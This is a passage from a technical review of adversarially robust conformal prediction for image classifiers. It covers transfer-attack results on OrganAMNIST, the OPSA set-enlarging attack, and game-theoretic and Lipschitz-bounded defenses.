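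On OrganAMNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack increased the undefended model's sets by 6.47 labels, from 1.27 to 7.74, but increased the specialists' sets by only 0.06 to 0.14. The specialists probably did so well because this was a transfer attack, aimed at another model. The attack would probably have succeeded if it had been run directly on them, as it did against Thakur and colleagues' retrained network.

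The study therefore does not show that any of these models would withstand an attacker who has its weights. The results on clean images are another reason for caution. The specialists' sets were about as small as the undefended model's on all three datasets, although robustness usually worsens performance on clean images. That would be unsurprising if the models had mainly learned to handle a fixed collection of altered images, or if the unstated budget was small.

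An attacker could also target the whole system, including the maximum and minimum classifiers and the random mixture. The game has no such option.

### Attacks missing from the game

FGSM, PGD and SPSA raise the classification loss, which is not quite what the attacker in the game wants. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that enlarges the sets directly. The team includes all four authors of the medical study. Their attack, OPSA, looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises

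$$\sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{Z(x+\delta)_k - Z(x+\delta)_y}{T}\right),$$

where $Z(x')_k$ is the model's raw score for label $k$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a small $T$, each term is close to 1 if label $k$ outscores the correct label and close to 0 if it does not. The sum therefore roughly counts the labels that the model ranks above the correct one. A set that lists labels in order of rank has to include all of them to reach the correct label. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's threshold or target coverage.

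On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, Bao and colleagues found that OPSA produced larger prediction sets than the existing attacks they tested. A defender who calibrated only on FGSM, PGD, SPSA, Carlini-Wagner and clean images would have no coverage guarantee against OPSA, and the equilibrium set size would no longer limit what the attacker could achieve. Bao and colleagues describe existing adversarial training for conformal prediction, including the family of specialists, as limited to specific attacks. They instead train one model against OPSA and report that the model also became more robust to other attacks.

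*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the medical study, uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet instead of medical images. It proves that the equilibrium strategy keeps coverage valid and minimises the worst-case set size, but only against an attacker limited to a known list of attacks.

Other methods avoid the list by limiting how much a label's score can change when the image changes slightly. RSCP began as one of these. Gendler and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* with a coverage guarantee against any attack algorithm within an $\ell_2$ budget. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. It bounds how far the coverage of ordinary conformal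 prediction could fall under attack, for every budget at once, and leaves the prediction sets at their ordinary size. Guaranteeing the full 90% coverage under attack often requires much larger sets, which is Bao and colleagues' main objection to earlier robust methods.
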